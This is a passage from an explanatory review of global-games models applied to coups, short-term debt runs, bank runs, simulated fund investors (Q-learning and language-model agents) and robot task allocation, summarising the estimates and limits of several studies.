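Baker and colleagues use b for the desirability of a coup and θ for its feasibility. Each is a weighted sum of country characteristics plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Whether an attempt occurs depends only on b, so the frequency of attempts determines the weights in b. Success depends on both b and θ, so the success rate among attempts then determines the weights in θ. To help separate b and θ, the main version lets coup-proofing (arrangements that make it harder to seize power) affect θ but not b.

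The data come from the Cline Center's record of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Coups took place in 839 of 10,764 country-years and succeeded in 376 of them. The main estimates use only 5,076 country-years and 398 coups, because information on country characteristics is often missing.

Most of the clear effects are on desirability. Coups are less common in countries that are richer, growing faster, more democratic or longer under the same regime. For a country with the average annual risk of 7.8 percent, the estimates imply that doubling income per person would lower the risk to about 6.2 percent. Risk also falls by a similar amount per decade for reasons these characteristics don't capture.

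The estimates for feasibility are less precise because only the 398 coups provide information about it. Surprisingly, regimes with more coup-proofing appear to be weaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments adopt these measures when they are already in danger.

They then use the model to ask how history might have differed if one characteristic had been higher by one standard deviation everywhere:

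| Change | Coup attempts | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 | 207 | 163 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 198 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

In the model, only desirability affects the number of attempts, so that number can't change in the last two rows. The coup-proofing row also depends on the surprising estimate, so reading that row as advice to governments would be a mistake.

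To estimate σ, the noise in private signals, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each coup. They assume that more than 90 percent of potential participants joined the coups recorded as popular, and fewer than 10 percent joined those recorded as conspiracies. If signals were almost exact, nearly everyone would join a coup that was going to succeed and almost nobody would join one that was going to fail. Popular coups that fail and conspiracies that succeed therefore indicate noise.

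Of 82 popular coups, 11 failed. None of the 198 conspiracies succeeded, probably because the Cline Center defines a conspiracy as a plot that the authorities stopped before anyone carried it out. The evidence on information is weak in other ways too. In the simulation, more reliable information reduces the number of popular failures from three to about one, and its estimated effect on the noise is no longer statistically significant when the participation limits are 80 and 20 percent.

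### What the coup estimates take for granted

In this model, unlike in an ordinary global game, the chance of success does not affect whether a coup attempt begins. If plotters avoid rich countries because their governments are hard to overthrow, the model will underestimate how desirable coups are there. Baker and colleagues find that the estimates barely change when they let coup-proofing affect desirability as well, but they still assume in this check that feasibility doesn't affect attempts.

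They also assume that people play a single equilibrium. As before, uniqueness requires σ/τ² to be at most √(2π), or about 2.51, where τ is now the standard deviation of regime strength around its predicted value. They set τ to 1, and in the version without country characteristics they estimate σ at 1.02, so the ratio is well below the limit.

That margin depends on setting τ = 1. This is a substantive claim about how much regimes differ, because θ is a share of people and coordination matters only when θ is between 0 and 1. In an ordinary statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, setting a standard deviation to 1 would only fix the units. If τ were 0.4 and the estimate of σ shrank in proportion, the ratio would be at the limit. Even a low ratio would not show that people play one equilibrium, because the estimation method treats any switching between equilibria as noise or as unobserved differences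 between countries.

The choice of τ also affects the estimates of how much coordination matters. In the version with almost exact signals and no country characteristics, the estimates imply that about 34 percent of challenged regimes would fall even if nobody joined the coup. Another 10 percent fall because enough people join. Almost three times as many, 28 percent, survive because too few people join, although they would have fallen if everyone had. The rest would survive even if everyone joined.

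The version that estimates σ fits less well. Its average regime strength implies that 47 percent of challenged regimes would fall even if nobody took part, which is more than the 45 percent that fell. The model is useful for organising hypotheses about coups, but its fit gives little independent support to the theory of global games.

### Runs on short-term debt in 2007

Financial runs leave better records, because lenders' decisions appear in payment and trading data. *Dynamic debt runs and financial fragility* (Schroth, Suarez and Taylor, 2014) studies conduits, which are investment vehicles that banks set up to hold long-term assets such as trade receivables and mortgage securities. The conduits borrowed for short periods and repaid old lenders with money from new ones. Between August and December 2007, the market for their debt shrank by $370 billion, or about a third, and by the end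 of the year about 40 percent of conduits had stopped renewing their debt.

In the model, loans mature at different times, so each lender has to consider whether later lenders will renew. Everyone sees the value of the conduit's assets, which changes randomly. Lenders run when the ratio of assets to debt falls below a threshold, which happens before the conduit is insolvent. As conditions worsen, the conduit has to offer new lenders higher interest, which leaves less for the existing ones. Lenders who foresee this ask for higher interest earlier, so debt builds up faster and runs are usually more likely than at a fixed interest rate.

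Schroth and colleagues fit this model to the 2007 data and then change one feature at a time. Late in a simulated crisis, the chance of a run within three months is 70 percent. It falls to 39 percent if lenders expect a forced sale to recover 92.9 percent of the assets' value instead of 92.0 percent. A one percent cut in debt relative to assets has almost the same effect. The average length of loans to the conduit would have to almost triple to reduce the risk as much.

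We would expect such sensitivity if lenders worry about each other, and the model accounts for 73 percent of the market's decline. However, it predicts too many runs on conduits with strong guarantees from their banks. Schroth and colleagues also say that their exercise can't show that coordination failure, rather than something else, explains the runs, because the method assumes that the model is true.

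### Bank runs in 2023 and before 1934

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) use confidential records of payments between banks to study the American bank runs of March 2023. They look for days when a bank's net outflow was more than five standard deviations above normal. They find runs on 22 banks, although only two, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed. A few large depositors caused most of the outflows.

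The 22 banks were weaker on average. They had less capital and cash, and 49 percent of their deposits were uninsured, compared with 39 percent at other banks. But these differences predict runs poorly. Nine of the 22 were not in the worst tenth of banks on any of four main measures of weakness, while 37 banks without runs were in the worst tenth on at least two. In a statistical model with many balance-sheet measures, the average estimated risk of a run was 10.9 percent for the banks that suffered runs and 3.3 percent for the others.

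Runs were also more common at banks with publicly traded shares (7.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent of other banks), and the gap remains after adjusting for the balance-sheet measures. Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence that public signals, such as a falling share price, helped depositors coordinate. In a June 2026 revision, they again find that both weak fundamentals and coordination played a role.

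The overlap between banks with and without runs doesn't refute a model with a single threshold. In such a model, depositors respond to the bank's true condition, which researchers can judge only roughly from its balance sheet. A bank that looks sound on paper may have had problems that its largest depositors knew about. The finding about traded shares is also ambiguous, because depositors can learn from a falling price both about the bank and about what other depositors have seen.

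For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search American newspapers from 1863 to 1934 and found 3,984 runs on individual banks. Runs were more likely at weak banks but also hit strong ones, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks. More banks survived a run than failed. Runs ended in failure 59 percent of the time at the weakest tenth of banks, but seldom at the strongest tenth. Survivors often raised new capital, borrowed from other banks or closed temporarily while examiners checked their books.

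In 53 cases, newspapers blamed a run on a false rumour or a misunderstanding. These are the closest historical examples of runs without a cause in the bank itself. Only 11 percent of these banks failed, and those that did were weak or fraudulent. Correia and colleagues conclude that runs rarely destroy sound banks, and that the idea that small shocks can ruin healthy banks should be qualified.

This is good evidence against the view that panic can strike any bank with equal effect. It is weaker evidence against Goldstein and Pauzner's model, in which panics destroy only banks that are weak but still solvent. Correia and colleagues point out that in the usual version of that model, where signals are almost exact, every run ends in the bank's failure. But if signals are noisier, some depositors run on banks slightly above the threshold, and those banks survive.

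None of these studies can separate weak fundamentals from failed coordination, because that would require knowing whether a weak bank that failed would have survived if its depositors had stayed.

### Investors that learn by trial and error

Simulations avoid this problem, since the experimenter chooses the fundamentals. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces human investors with artificial agents. In the simulation, 30 of a fund's 50 investors can choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays up to twice the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1, but it pays less as more investors redeem, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

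Staying is the collective action here, and its difficulty is the share of the other investors who must stay to make it worthwhile. At a strength of 0.55, staying is worthwhile only if at least 16 of the other 29 investors stay. At 0.60, nine are enough. Whatever the others do, an investor does best to redeem below 0.50 and to stay above 0.77.

One group of agents uses Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each agent starts with no information about the rules and keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action at each level of strength. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to learn more, and does this less often as training goes on. After each choice, it moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Each training run lasts 500,000 rounds.

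When all the agents see the fund's strength, they learn in every training run to redeem together below a strength of about 0.56 and to stay together above it. Anand and colleagues note that this matches the cutoff of 0.558 for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by coin toss. The global-game prediction, which uses the uniform rank belief instead, is 0.572 by their formula. They tested strengths in steps of 0.025, which is too coarse to distinguish the two predictions clearly.

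Q-learning agents redeem too often when the fund can default. In this version, the fund pays out with probability equal to its strength, and otherwise those who stayed get nothing. Average payments are the same as before, so the theory predicts no change. Yet the agents now redeem at strengths up to about 0.85, including strengths at which staying is best whatever the others do.

The updating rule explains why. At a strength of 0.80, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default lowers an agent's estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the payoff of 1 from redeeming. Five defaults in a row occur only about once in 3,000 sequences of five rounds, but training is long enough for this to happen repeatedly. An agent that has switched to redeeming learns about staying only from its random choices, which become rare. Anand and colleagues call this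 the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and never sits on a stove again. The error begins in each agent's own learning, but every agent that redeems then makes staying less attractive to the rest.

Yang has studied the currency attack in a similar way, and Anand and colleagues report that two Q-learning speculators can set off an attack in that model. A game with two agents can't show whether the coin-toss belief or the uniform rank belief describes the learners better, because the two beliefs are the same when there is only one opponent.

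### Investors that reason in words

The other agents in *Ex Machina* are copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors is a separate request to the model, with the rules and payoffs in the prompt. The agents play only once, so they cannot learn from results.

| What the agents face | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
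| Everyone sees the fund's strength | All switch together at about 0.56 | Some redeem and some stay at intermediate strengths |
| Private signals, errors up to 0.01 | Close to the predicted cutoff | Close to the predicted cutoff |
| Private signals, errors up to 0.05 | More redemptions than predicted | Close to the predicted cutoff |
| Everyone sees the strength, fund may default | Too many redemptions, up to about 0.85 | Almost no effect |

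When the strength is public, the language-model agents form different expectations of each other, even with identical prompts. At a strength of 0.55, some stay because they expect everyone to choose the best joint outcome. Others redeem because they expect caution, treat both actions as equally likely or plan for the worst case. With private signals, all 30 assume that the others use a cutoff and try to work out where it is. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people coordinated at least as well when everyone saw the prize as when they had private signals.

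As the cost of selling assets rises from 5 to 35 percent, the predicted cutoff rises from 0.51 to 0.61, and unnecessary redemptions by the language-model agents increase about as much as the theory predicts.

The agents' behavior does not match the theory exactly. Anand and colleagues describe one round in detail, with a strength of 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, in which 16 of the 30 agents redeemed. Their formula predicts about 22, and random variation in the signals would usually change that number by only two or three. One round is little evidence, but it suggests that the agents redeem slightly less readily than the equilibrium predicts.

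A more serious doubt is whether the model derives the answer or recalls it. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement under public information rules out mere recall. But in the games with private signals, the model's written reasoning sometimes identifies the problem as a global game, whose solution is in textbooks. The researchers tested other wordings, including one that never mentions a fund and led to fewer redemptions, but only for the game in which everyone sees the strength. A disguised version of the private-signal game would be a better test.

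### Robot teams

Engineers who build teams of robots choose the payoffs and can measure the sensor noise, so they can use the theory to design behaviour instead of explaining it. Swarm engineers had already borrowed a rule from biologists' models of ants, in which an ant becomes steadily more likely to start a task as the need for it grows. In 2016, Anshul Kanakia, Behrouz Touri and Nikolaus Correll modelled task sharing as a global game and showed that such smooth response curves can be equilibrium behaviour. The robots don't need to communicate or model each other.

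A strict cutoff produces a smooth curve when sensors are noisy. With the linear payoff and a flat prior, the cutoff is 1/2 for a team of any size, so robots don't need a count of their teammates. However, some effort is wasted. If readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, about three robots in a team of 20 would turn up for a task that needs 12.

In Logan Beaver's 2025 method for teams of different kinds of robots, each robot gains more from an urgent task but less from one that many others have taken, which spreads the team over several tasks. These payoffs lack the strategic complementarity behind the usual uniqueness result, so the method uses the framework of global games more than its main theorem.

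Vasconcelos and Touri studied how often robots with noisy sensors make the same choice. They found that robots following equilibrium rules can agree less often than robots following simpler rules, under which each treats its own reading as exact, even though the equilibrium rules give a higher expected payoff. An engineer therefore has to choose between maximizing how often the robots agree and maximizing their expected payoff.
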